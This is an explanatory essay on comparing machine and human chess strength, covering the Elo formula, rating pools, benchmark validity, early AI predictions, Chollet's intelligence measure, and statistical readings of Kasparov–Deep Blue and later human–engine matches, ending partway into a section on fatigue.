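# Machine and human performance over time, and what chess and other fixed tests show about general capability

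## What is being compared, and how chess strength is measured

Programmers wrote the first chess programs in the 1950s, and a beginner could beat them. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and today a free program on an ordinary laptop plays better than any human. Chess is a fixed-task contest, meaning a competition or test whose rules and task stay the same over the years. The question is what we can infer about machines' general capability when they gain on people at one such task year after year. General capability is the ability to do well across many different tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared the machine for.

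Arguments about this question often run three claims together:

1. A machine beat a person at the task.
2. Machines are improving faster than people at the task.
3. Machines are becoming more capable in general.

A match result shows that a machine beat a person, but not how fast machines are improving compared with people, since the same machine might have won five years earlier if anyone had arranged the match. Comparing rates of improvement requires at least two measurements of machines and two of people, taken years apart on a scale that did not change in between. Machines can improve faster than people while still losing every game. For example, a program that goes from beginner to decent club player in three years is improving faster than the world champion. A claim about general capability needs results from other tasks, or an argument that chess can stand in for them, because a program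 built only for chess could be stronger than every living grandmaster and still be unable to play draughts.

### Why chess has such a long record

Chess is unusually well suited to comparing machines and people over time. Its rules have changed little for centuries, and *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) dates the modern form of the game to the late Renaissance. A win scores 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0, so nobody has to judge how well anyone played. Human results also survive from more than a century before the first chess programs. Arpad Elo, a physicist who chaired the rating committee of the United States Chess Federation, gathered match and tournament tables for about a hundred masters, going back to 1846.

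Elo contrasted chess with the mile race, in which runners from different centuries can be compared by their times. The first record in his series, from 1865, was 4 minutes 44.3 seconds. Runners took twenty seconds off it in the next nine years, then needed another seventy years to take off twenty more. A chess score has no unit like the second. Seven points out of ten is a good result against grandmasters but a poor one against schoolchildren, so any measure of chess strength has to take account of who the opponents were.

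### The Elo formula

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players. The United States federation published its first list of Elo ratings in 1960 and FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted the system in 1970, as Howard (2026), in *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, recounts. With D for the player's rating minus the opponent's, the usual formula is:

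expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 300 rating points, the exponent is −300/400, or −0.75, and 10 to that power is about 0.178. Dividing 1 by 1.178 gives 0.849, so the stronger player should score about 85 points in 100 games. That could be 85 wins and 15 losses, or 70 wins and 30 draws. For the weaker player, D is −300, and the same formula gives the remaining 15 points.

The stronger player's expected score divided by the weaker player's is 10^(D/400), where D is the stronger player's rating lead. Every 400 points of lead multiplies this ratio by ten, and a 300-point lead makes it about 5.6 to 1. When leads are added together, their ratios multiply. If Anna is rated 300 points above Boris and Boris is rated 300 above Clara, Anna's ratio against Clara is 5.6 times 5.6, or roughly 32 to 1, which means about 97 points in 100 games. Conveniently, the formula gives this figure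 even if Anna and Clara have never played each other, but it is a prediction and could be wrong.

Elo did not start from this formula. He assumed that a player has good days and bad days, that the quality of play follows the bell-shaped normal curve around the player's average, and that one standard deviation of it (the usual measure of spread) equals 200 rating points. The gap between two players' performances then has a standard deviation of 200 times the square root of 2, about 283 points. A 300-point lead is 1.06 of those, and the normal curve turns that into an expected score of 0.856. The formula above comes from a slightly different curve, the logistic, which is easier to compute. Elo printed the two side by side:

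| Rating lead | Expected score, formula above | Expected score, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 0.638 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 300 | 0.849 | 0.856 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 0.923 |
| 600 | 0.969 | 0.983 |

The choice between the two curves hardly matters for everyday purposes. *Some comments on the Rating system*, in an older edition of FIDE's handbook, calls the formula a close approximation to the official tables. The regulations that FIDE (2023) approved still use a table, which gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.85 for any lead from 291 to 302 points. The curves differ more at large leads. With a 600-point gap, the weaker player is expected to score about 3 points in 100 games on one curve and fewer than 2 on the other. Elo thought there were too few games between badly mismatched players to settle which curve was right. When FIDE updates the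 rating of a player below 2650, it counts any gap above 400 points as 400. So a claim that a machine is rated 600 or 800 points above a person rests on the part of the scale with the least evidence.

A second rule updates ratings after an event. The new rating equals the old one plus K times the difference between the actual score and the expected score. The constant K sets how fast ratings react; FIDE uses 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Suppose a grandmaster with a K of 10 plays someone rated 300 points lower. The grandmaster gains 1.5 points for a win, loses 3.5 for a draw and loses 8.5 for a defeat. A player whose rating is too low will tend to score more than expected, so the rating will rise until the actual and expected scores match on average.

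### Performance ratings

A performance rating measures a player's strength in a single match or tournament rather than over a career. It is the Elo rating at which the player's results would be the expected ones. In practice, federations take the average rating of the opponents and add the rating difference that corresponds to the player's percentage score. Someone who scores 85 percent against opponents averaging 2500 has a performance rating of 2796, because FIDE's table converts 85 percent into a lead of 296 points. This is also the natural way to estimate the strength of a machine that has no rating yet, provided that its opponents have ratings.

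Two weaknesses matter for matches between people and machines. One is that chance affects the score. Elo wanted at least thirty games before trusting a rating based on them. If two equal players play thirty games without draws, the binomial formula gives each player's score a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, or 9 percent of the total. Scoring 59 percent instead of 50 corresponds to an advantage of about 65 rating points. Over six games, the standard deviation is about 1.2 points, or 20 percent, which corresponds to about 150 rating points. Draws reduce the spread, but a one-point margin in a short match is still weak evidence about which side is stronger.

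The other weakness is that a player who wins every game has no definite performance rating, since any sufficiently high number would fit the results. By convention, FIDE enters a notional lead of 800 points. Once a machine beats every human opponent in every game, more games against people show only that it is much stronger.

### Rating pools

A rating pool is a group of players who play one another, which makes their ratings comparable. Ratings from different pools look the same, so it is easy to forget that they aren't directly comparable. Elo acknowledged that the numbers are arbitrary. He took 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because American players were used to it. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating in a pool would change no prediction.

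Howard reports that Claude Bloodgood was second on the American list in 1997, with a rating of 2789. Bloodgood was in prison, where he had organised many events for a very small group of low-rated inmates and gained hundreds of points from them. A writer who looked at his games put his real strength at 2300 at best. Each rating update may have followed the rules, but the group had too little contact with outside players for anyone to correct the result.

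Limited contact between two groups of players can be enough to put them on the same rating scale. At the 1972 Brazilian championship, six of the nineteen players already had ratings, averaging 2317.5. From their scores, Elo calculated that these six were about 102 points above the field's average, which was therefore 2216. He could then give each of the other thirteen a provisional rating on the same scale. Chess engines, programs built only to choose chess moves, now play mostly against other engines, and lists such as the Swedish rating list rank them. The difference between an engine's rating on such a list and a grandmaster's FIDE rating is meaningful only to the extent that games between engines and people connect the two pools.

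### Strength relative to whom?

Elo ratings measure only relative strength, because the formula uses the differences between ratings. If every player in the world improved by the same amount, a player who used to score 85 percent against a rival would still score 85 percent, and no rating would change. A flat line on a rating chart is therefore compatible with steady progress by everyone. In the mile race, such progress would show up as faster times.

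Ratings can also change while skill stays the same, as Elo described. A typical player enters the pool as a weak junior with, say, 1200 points, improves, and retires decades later at 1800. The player gained the extra 600 points from opponents and takes them out of the pool on retiring. Unless administrators add new points, ratings fall even for people who play as well as before, which is called deflation. This may have happened in the United States in the 1990s. The statistician Mark Glickman's page *US Chess Ratings* presents an analysis he made with Ken Sloan, in which the ratings of players aged 35 to 45, an arguably stable group, generally declined over the decade. He calls this only possible evidence of deflation, which seems right, because the players might have got worse.

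Administrators also shift the scale on purpose. According to Howard, FIDE added 100 points to the ratings of almost all the women on its list in 1987, and in 2024 it added varying amounts to the ratings of players below 2000. Elo thought that careful management could keep a given rating close to the same level of play across decades. He also argued that overlapping careers could link generations, because many masters play for twenty-five years or more and hold a steady level for ten or fifteen of them. But he recognized that ratings were imprecise, and Howard quotes him comparing the rating of players to measuring a cork bobbing on rough water with a yardstick tied to a rope swaying in the wind. Researchers who want a check from outside the rating pool now grade the moves themselves by comparing them with an engine's choices.

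Rising machine ratings and flat human ratings don't necessarily show that machines are improving faster than people. Human ratings may be flat because all the players improved together, and ratings from different pools of players may not be on the same scale.

### Benchmarks and what they measure

Most tests of AI systems have no opponent. Researchers instead compare systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A simple benchmark might be two hundred arithmetic word problems, scored by the percentage answered correctly. The human baseline is the human score that a machine's score is compared with. If a class of sixteen-year-olds averages 80 percent on the word problems, a program that scores 85 percent is above the baseline. The same program might fall below the baseline if the testers had recruited accountants, so whether a machine has passed "human level" depends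 on which humans took the test.

A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If five programs all get 98 or 99 percent of the word problems right, the small gaps between them may only reflect errors in the answer key. Games between chess engines largely avoid this problem because the opponents also improve, but games against people don't, since engines that win every game all get the same perfect score.

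Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. If the word problems are meant to test mathematical reasoning, a program that had seen the same problems and answers in training could get full marks without reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, uses intelligence as an example. If a benchmark has high construct validity for intelligence, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent, but if the validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

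The Elo rating works well as a measure of chess strength because it predicts chess results, and every tournament tests those predictions again. Nothing tests it in this way as a measure of general capability, because only chess results go into it.

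## What winning at chess was expected to show

The people who wrote the first chess programs hoped to learn about much more than chess. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, published the first article on chess programming, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, in 1950. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, by the historian Ensmenger (2011), recounts that Shannon chose the game because its moves and goal are sharply defined and because it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Most people also believed that playing chess takes thought, so a good chess program would force them either to admit that machines might think or to "further restrict our concept" of thinking. Shannon also listed machines that would translate languages, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions, and he thought all of them possible in the immediate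 future.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who had written a chess program of their own, went further in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958). Chess has no dice to hide a player's mistakes, and nobody can work it out completely, so they thought that winning had to come from better thinking. Anyone who built a successful chess machine, they wrote, "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". (Ensmenger credits the line to a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but it was already in the 1958 paper.)

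In November 1957, Simon gave a banquet address that he had prepared with Newell, later published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). It made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, computers would prove an important new theorem, they would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

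Simon and Newell's optimism rested on heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow the search for an answer without guaranteeing one. Computers were already good at problems with a clear goal and a known method of calculation. They thought heuristics would let computers handle vaguer problems too, such as drafting a sick-leave policy. They expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind.

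The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten. Even if it had come true on time, the meaning of the win would have been unclear, because the 1958 sentence about the core of intellectual endeavor can support at least three inferences. The first is that a machine can't play championship chess without general intelligence. The second is that chess skill goes with general intelligence in machines, as many people assume it does in humans. The third is that in working out how to play chess, researchers might find methods that work on other problems.

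### Does chess require general intelligence?

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built exclusively for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought any program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and preferred to talk about poetry. Davis, a computer scientist who quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembered finding this far-fetched even at the time.

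Deep Blue refuted that expectation in 1997, when it beat Garry Kasparov mostly by searching. It considered each of its legal moves, then each reply, then each answer to that, for six or more steps. It scored the resulting positions and picked the move that led to the best score it could get against good replies. It could evaluate up to 330 million positions a second, according to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013), while Kasparov could evaluate only a few dozen.

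Ensmenger gives 38 as the average number of legal moves in a position. Looking six moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, therefore means searching 38⁶, or about 3 billion, sequences. Deep Blue at top speed could search these in around nine seconds without shortcuts. One very effective shortcut is to stop examining replies to a move once the program finds one that refutes it.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave an example of how differently people and programs can reach the same answer. In an endgame position from Hans Berliner's 1974 dissertation, White wins by walking the king around a chain of pawns and capturing one from behind. A good human player sees that Black's king has to stay close to a dangerous white pawn, so the exact squares it moves between hardly matter. Berliner had argued that a program looking five moves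 ahead would miss the plan. *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (McCarthy, 1989) reports that when McCarthy had programs at the world computer championship try the position, they all solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds.

Kasparov (2010) wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way that a programmable alarm clock is intelligent, though he called the result an impressive human achievement by the IBM team. During the match, one of the machine's sacrifices made so little sense to him that he suspected either human interference or a flash of creativity, and the worry contributed to his final defeat. The magazine Distillations reports that Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, later revealed that the move was a glitch. Kasparov, then the world champion, could not tell from the moves alone what kind of process had produced them.

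Championship chess doesn't require general intelligence, because a machine that could do nothing else beat the champion. People may still need general abilities to become champions, because they can't examine millions of positions a second.

### Does chess skill go with general intelligence in a machine?

If people who play chess well also tend to do well at other intellectual tasks, then a stranger's chess rating would be some evidence, though not proof, of that person's other abilities. It would be natural to read a machine's rating in the same way.

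McCarthy explained why this can go wrong with an example from intelligence testing. Children who can repeat a long string of digits tend to do well at other mental tasks, perhaps because the test measures how much information they can handle at once. But even a very limited computer can repeat digits easily, so its success on the test doesn't show that it has the other abilities these children have.

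McCarthy's explanation in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) starts with the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who suggested that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ in quantities, which McCarthy took to be things like speed and memory. If Jensen was right, a person with a better memory should do better at many tasks, and success at one would predict success at the others. Computers have plenty of speed and memory, but McCarthy thought they had only the mechanisms that programmers understood well enough to build. Programmers might know how to build a mechanism that children develop in their teens but have no idea how to build one that two-year-olds have.

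Kasparov made a similar point in August 2026, in interview excerpts published in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026). He said that chess turned out to be relatively easy for machines, while picking up an object or recognizing a face, which toddlers do without effort, turned out to be extraordinarily difficult to automate. Phones can now recognize faces despite that difficulty. The comparison still adds to his alarm-clock remark. People had ranked tasks by how hard humans find them and assumed that a machine that could do the hardest ones would already have mastered the easier ones.

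McCarthy's argument applies best to programs in which people code each ability separately. If a single training process gives a system many abilities at once, its scores on different tasks might well rise together. Researchers would have to test this in the systems themselves, because they can't infer it from the correlation in humans.

### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

In the mid-1960s the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use in experiments. McCarthy, who made the comparison famous, thought Kronrod might have been defending himself against physicists who resented the computer time he was using for a chess match.

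McCarthy imagined someone asking the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 why he didn't study elephants, which are far more useful than flies. Morgan could have replied that fruit flies produce a new generation in two weeks and that thousands of them fit in a bottle. He studied them to understand inheritance, not to breed better flies. Chess could likewise be a convenient subject for studying how problem solving works. This defence of chess research holds even though Deep Blue was narrow, since researchers can still learn something general from building a narrow program.

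McCarthy came to think that computer chess had wasted the opportunity. By 1989 he was complaining that its practitioners were mostly sportsmen and businessmen who published too little about how their programs worked. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a review for *Science* just after Deep Blue's victory, he compared them to geneticists who had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

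McCarthy pointed to specific ways of reasoning that chess programmers gave up or did without. Early programs discarded unpromising moves and examined only the rest, as people do. But they sometimes threw out good moves, so around 1969 programmers switched to examining every move, and the programs played better. An early Soviet program could recognize that a move was probably bad because a similar move had failed in a similar position. Programmers gave that up as well, and McCarthy said that later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. People also divide a position into parts, think about each one, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs like Deep Blue would face so many possible moves at each step that they couldn't look far ahead.

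If McCarthy was right, chess programs got stronger partly because programmers removed the methods that harder problems would need. Results on a fixed task can therefore improve while programs become less general. Ensmenger reaches a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. Chess attracted researchers because it had tournaments, a large literature and enthusiasts around the world, but the tree-search methods that won tournaments drew attention away from approaches that might have generalized. He thinks computer chess produced little fundamental theory. The harm from neglecting other approaches is more speculative than the lack of theory, because it is hard to know what the same people would have discovered if they had worked on something else.

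Some chess research proved useful beyond chess. *Allen Newell*, published by National Academies Press, recounts that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote their chess program in the same family of programming languages as their General Problem Solver, a program meant to handle many kinds of problems. Those languages introduced list processing and other techniques that programmers now take for granted. McCarthy's student Barbara Liskov found that chess books teach endgames largely by showing how to tell whether one position is better than another. McCarthy praised her work and believed AI needed comparisons of that sort. Funders weren't always impressed. When McCarthy told a manager at the US defence research agency in the 1970s that a student's chess program had contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general, the manager asked that the student not thank the agency in the dissertation.

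AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, is the best evidence that methods used in chess can work on other problems. In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) contrast it with Deep Blue, which its makers had tailored to chess alone. AlphaZero's learning method also worked for Go. They also count AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a product of the same principles, but the connection is loose because AlphaFold learned from known proteins, not from self-play. AlphaZero's success at chess showed that its method was general, but the method grew out of work on Go rather than chess research.

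Go was McCarthy's favourite example of what brute force couldn't do. A Go player has up to 361 moves to choose from, so looking six moves ahead from an empty board means checking about 2 quadrillion sequences, which would take more than ten weeks at Deep Blue's speed. McCarthy said that dividing the board into parts was "absolutely necessary" for Go. Then AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the best human players without anyone programming it to divide the board. Its neural networks may have learned to do something equivalent, but McCarthy had still made a version of the mistake he had seen others make about chess, by assuming that a machine would need a mechanism because people use it.

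### Chollet's argument: how the skill was acquired

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the French AI researcher François Chollet, gives a general account of what goes wrong in these inferences. Chollet argues that skill at chess is reasonable evidence of a person's general ability, because people have to learn chess using abilities that they can also use to learn other things. A machine may have acquired the skill in a different way, in which case it is much weaker evidence of general ability.

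Chollet describes two ways developers can give a system skill at a known task. They can build in knowledge of the task, or they can let the system practice as much as it needs. An extreme case would be a table that lists the best move in every chess position. Kasparov puts the number of legal positions at 10⁴⁰, so nobody could build the table, but a machine that looked up its moves in it would play perfect chess without being able to learn anything, and would be useless if one rule changed.

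Chollet concludes that we should judge intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a given level of skill at one task, his measure has roughly this form:

efficiency = difficulty of generalization / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalization is harder the less a system's knowledge and practice have prepared it for the situations in the test. Chollet averages the result over a range of tasks, because a system might learn one game quickly by luck or because it was designed for that game. Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge of an unfamiliar board game and both reach the level of a good club player, one after 200 practice games and the other after 2 million. They would have the same Elo rating, but the quicker learner would score far higher on Chollet's measure.

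Deep Blue's skill came largely from what its engineers built in. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules but played many millions of games against itself. Neither had to learn efficiently to beat people. To test for efficient learning, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

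The quantities in Chollet's proposal are hard to measure because he defines them using the length of the shortest computer program that would do a given job, which no general procedure can calculate. It's also unclear how to count what evolution has given people, such as an innate sense that objects persist when out of sight. In practice, Chollet addresses this by designing tests that assume only basic knowledge people have early in life, so that people and machines start from a similar place.

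A deeper objection is that learning efficiently and being capable are different things. A system might need a thousand times more practice than a person and still do well at many tasks, including some that nobody prepared it for. Employers and people worried about misuse would care what the system could do. Chollet's argument is a strong reason not to infer general capability from chess, but it doesn't show that a system that needed a lot of practice has little general capability.

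### Moving the standard

AI researchers have long complained that people redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. *Happy Deep Blue Day* (Davies, 2006) repeats a joke from the field that AI stands for "Almost Implemented", because a task stops looking intelligent once a program can do it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott noticed the same reaction to Kasparov's defeat in 1997. The year before, he had told his students that computers were many years from challenging the best human players. After the match, he wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) that many people were rushing to assure everyone that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI.

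The complaint has some merit. If people apply Shannon's second option to every success, concluding each time that the task never needed intelligence, then no result could ever count as evidence that machines are becoming intelligent.

But sometimes the test was bad. If a pupil gets full marks by finding the answer key, the teacher should set a new exam. Likewise, redefinition is justified when the critic can explain which ability the test was supposed to detect and how the machine passed without it. The critic should also name another result that would count. Redefinition is evasion if the only objection to the old test is that a machine passed it, or if no performance could meet the new standard.

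It also helps to check when the critic first objected. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981) reports a dinner conversation in which McCarthy was already unhappy with brute-force chess, so he didn't invent the objection to explain away Deep Blue. Hofstadter's case is more mixed. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he asks, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", since it reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. That is a fair reply from someone who had wanted AI to explain human thinking almost from the start of his career. But a machine can be very capable without explaining anything about people, and Hofstadter's 1979 prediction that only a general intelligence would beat everyone at chess was wrong regardless of what AI research should aim for.

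Kasparov also committed himself in advance, in a 1989 interview that Winter translates in *Chess and Computers*. He called the idea that a computer would ever be world champion ridiculous, and said no program would ever surpass human intelligence, in which he included intuition and imagination. After losing to Deep Blue, he decided that it had won without intuition or imagination, and by 2026 he was describing chess as relatively easy for machines. He had changed his mind about chess but kept his view of intelligence, which seems reasonable given how Deep Blue worked. But in the 1989 interview he also asked whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview. Chatbots now write poems and could conduct that interview. Kasparov could say that they do this without imagination, but he would need to explain what a reader or an interviewee would notice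 if they had it.

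## Matches between human champions and machines

In October 1989, Kasparov played two games in New York against Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, and won both. The same year, he called the idea of a computer world champion ridiculous. Sports Illustrated's *It's Mind Over Matter, 2-0* (1989) gives the ratings as 2795 for Kasparov and 2551 for the machine. A player with a 244-point lead should score about 80 percent, so his two wins were no great surprise. The computer had stayed in Pittsburgh. Its moves were sent to New York by telephone and someone there moved the pieces, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989). Chess Programming Wiki quotes the designers as saying that they had half expected the result but still found the machine's play disappointing.

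Seventeen years later, a program on a two-processor computer beat the world champion without losing a game. These are the main matches from 1989 to 2006, with the machine's score first:

| Date | Match | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 1989 | Deep Thought v Kasparov | 0–2 | Fast games; six processors |
| Feb 1996 | Deep Blue v Kasparov | 2–4 | Two hours each for 40 moves; 256 processors |
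| May 1997 | Deep Blue v Kasparov | 3½–2½ | Same time limit; 512 chess chips; IBM could change the program between games |
| Oct 2002 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | 4–4 | Program frozen; Kramnik had a copy for months |
| Jan–Feb 2003 | Deep Junior v Kasparov | 3–3 | About 3 million positions a second |
| Nov 2003 | X3D Fritz v Kasparov | 2–2 | Virtual board, 3D glasses, spoken moves |
| Oct 2004 | Hydra, Deep Junior and Fritz v Topalov, Ponomariov and Karjakin (Bilbao) | 8½–3½ | 16 processors, 4 processors and a laptop |
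| June 2005 | Hydra v Adams | 5½–½ | 32 processors with special chess hardware |
| Nov 2005 | Hydra, Deep Junior and Fritz v Kasimdzhanov, Khalifman and Ponomariov (Bilbao) | 8–4 | 32 processors, a dual-core machine and a laptop |
| Nov–Dec 2006 | Deep Fritz v Kramnik | 4–2 | Two processors; Kramnik had an earlier copy and could see the opening book |

Match conditions differed enough to affect the scores. In 1997 Kasparov had no access to Deep Blue's recent games, while its team could study hundreds of his. Before the 2002 match, Kramnik practised against a copy of Fritz, and if a game went past move 56 he could stop for the night and use Fritz to analyse the position.

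Harding, in *How Much Longer Can Man Match the Computer?*, points out that faster games favour the machine, because people who are short of time make tactical blunders. In 1998 the program Rebel beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, by 5–3. It won the five-minute games 3–1 and the fifteen-minute games 1½–½, but lost the games at normal tournament speed ½–1½.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

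Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in Philadelphia in 1996. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Beats World Chess Champion*, this was the first time a machine had beaten a world champion under classic tournament conditions. Kasparov used all but five minutes of his time, while Deep Blue used only 70 minutes. He then found weaknesses in its play and won three of the remaining five games. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six in the rematch.

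IBM returned with a machine that examined roughly 200 million positions a second, twice as many as before, with a peak of 330 million. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster, had spent months improving its chess knowledge. Kasparov won the first game in the usual way, giving up some material for a position that the machine misjudged. In the second, Deep Blue slowly outplayed him and he resigned. The next day his team told him that he could have drawn from the final position by checking the king indefinitely.

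Kasparov suspected human interference partly because of this game, in which Deep Blue found a subtle bishop move but missed the draw. Schaeffer and Plaat offer a simpler explanation, which is that the consequences of the bishop move lay within the depth that Deep Blue searched, and the drawing line lay a few moves beyond it.

After three draws, Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on the seventh move of the last game and resigned on the nineteenth. If he had found the draw in the second game and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. Schaeffer and Plaat called the victory a milestone but declined to conclude that the machine was better than the best human. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. They also noted that Deep Blue had not yet shown its strength against other top grandmasters, whose styles might suit it less.

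### How much six games show

Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, so it averaged 0.583 points a game. Turning the Elo formula around gives the rating lead that would make this the expected score:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(0.583 / 0.417) = 58 points

To see how far luck could have moved the score, start with two equal players, who average half a point per game. A win or a loss is half a point away from that average and a draw is exactly on it. The variance (the average squared distance) is therefore ¼ if every game has a winner, and ⅛ if half of them are draws, as in this match. The standard deviation for one game is the square root of ⅛, or 0.354. For the average of six games it is smaller:

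0.354 / √6 = 0.144

A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard deviations, here 0.283 points a game, to each side of the observed score, so it runs from 0.300 to 0.866 points a game. Putting these two scores into the formula for the lead gives −147 and +324. The match is therefore compatible with a Deep Blue anywhere from about 150 rating points weaker than Kasparov to about 320 stronger.

A six-game match between equals can be modeled by tossing a coin twice for each game and giving the machine half a point for each head. Two heads are a win, two tails are a loss, and half the games are draws on average. Under this model, a machine as strong as its opponent has a 39 percent chance of scoring 3½ or more out of 6, which requires at least seven heads in twelve tosses. At Deep Blue's scoring rate, it would take about 70 games before the 95 percent interval excluded equality.

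Even this calculation is a little generous, because it treats the games as independent. Kasparov wrote afterwards that the second game left a scar and kept him from concentrating properly in the rest. The IBM team could also adjust the program overnight. The match shows that a machine could beat the champion over six games, which many people had doubted, but it is a very poor measurement of the gap between them.

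### Sonas's study of 742 games

Six years later, machines still had no clear lead over human champions. In *Man vs Machine* (October 2003), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who had calculated historical ratings for thousands of players, set out to measure the gap and how fast each side was improving. He thought the Swedish list overstated how well engines would do against people, so he looked at games between engines and people.

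He collected every game he could find, except blitz games, between a player rated 2700 or higher and a program on state-of-the-art hardware, then added up the score for each match or tournament. The last seven events had all ended level, and neither side had won one in five years. A tournament could also count as a draw, as at Dortmund in 2000, where Deep Junior scored 2½ out of 5 against the opponents rated above 2700.

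Seven ties in a row are weaker evidence of equality than they seem. Under the coin model, two equal players tie a six-game match 23 percent of the time, and a machine 50 points stronger than its opponent ties it 20 percent of the time. If all seven events had been six-game matches, seven ties would have been only about 2.4 times as likely between equal players as with a machine 50 points stronger.

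The second part of the series, also on ChessBase, covers 742 games played over fifteen years. Sonas included a machine only if it was among the eight best engines of its day, and he grouped the games into three-year spans. The machines' performance ratings rose by roughly 30 points a year. Because he measured these ratings against human opponents, this would mean machines were gaining about 30 points a year on people, however fast people were improving.

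But Sonas found that machines had recently improved only against players rated below 2550, but not against higher-rated players, roughly the top 200 in the world. Until the middle of 2001, a machine almost never finished an event against rated humans with at least four more wins than losses. After that, five different machines played seven events against players below 2550 and reached that margin every time. Over the same few years, the top 20 were drawing their matches with machines, and the rest of the top 200 were still scoring 35 to 40 percent, which corresponds to a machine lead of about 70 to 110 rating points.

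Sonas concluded that the best machines and the top 20 human players were both improving, with no measurable gap between them and no measurable difference in how fast they were improving. He thought the deadlock might well last another ten years, and he didn't think it inevitable that machines would pull ahead.

The split is hard to reconcile with the Elo system, which gives each player a single rating meant to apply against all opponents. If the machines had really improved, they should have gained against strong and weak opponents alike. Top grandmasters may have learned how to play against computers while weaker players hadn't. There may also have been too few games to detect the improvement. An average span had about 150 games, and only some of them were against the stronger group. With 50 games in a span, a performance rating would be uncertain by about 70 points either way, and the change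 from one span to the next by nearly 100. Three years of progress at 30 points a year could easily go undetected.

The overall trend was also uneven. *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) gives the machines' performance rating as 2444 for 1995 to 1997, 2647 for 1998 to 2000, and only 62 points higher for 2001 to 2003. The rating thus rose by almost 70 points a year, then by about 20. A line through the last two periods would have given a very different forecast from a line through all three.

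Some of the movement may also come from the choice of opponents. In August 2003 the program Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in each of two tournaments at the same place in Argentina. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) gives it performance ratings of about 2740 and 2620, which differ only because the second field was 120 points weaker. Sonas also noticed that machines in general scored less than expected against much weaker players and more than expected against players rated above 2600.

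Chrilly Donninger, a statistician who wrote the program Brutus and later Hydra, replied that this was a known flaw of the rating curve, which underestimates the weaker player's chances when the gap is large. In *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?*, Donninger (2003) argued that Shredder had met weaker opponents in the second tournament, not that it had got worse. He also complained that Sonas gave ratings without confidence intervals, and estimated that even 1,000 games leave an uncertainty of about 10 points either way.

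### Fatigue and playing style

Sonas found that machines did better against a person as a match went on. In tournaments where people and computers both took part, they did about equally well at the start, in the middle and at the end. He thought fatigue was the likely cause. When two people play a match, both get tired and the effect mostly cancels, but a computer doesn't tire. He admitted there could be other reasons, such as players using up their prepared opening surprises in the first games.

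Before Kasparov's match with X3D Fritz in November 2003, Sonas estimated in *Putting his money where his stats are* (2003) that Kasparov would play 40 points worse in the third and fourth games than in the first two, and that he would have played 130 points worse in a fifth and sixth.

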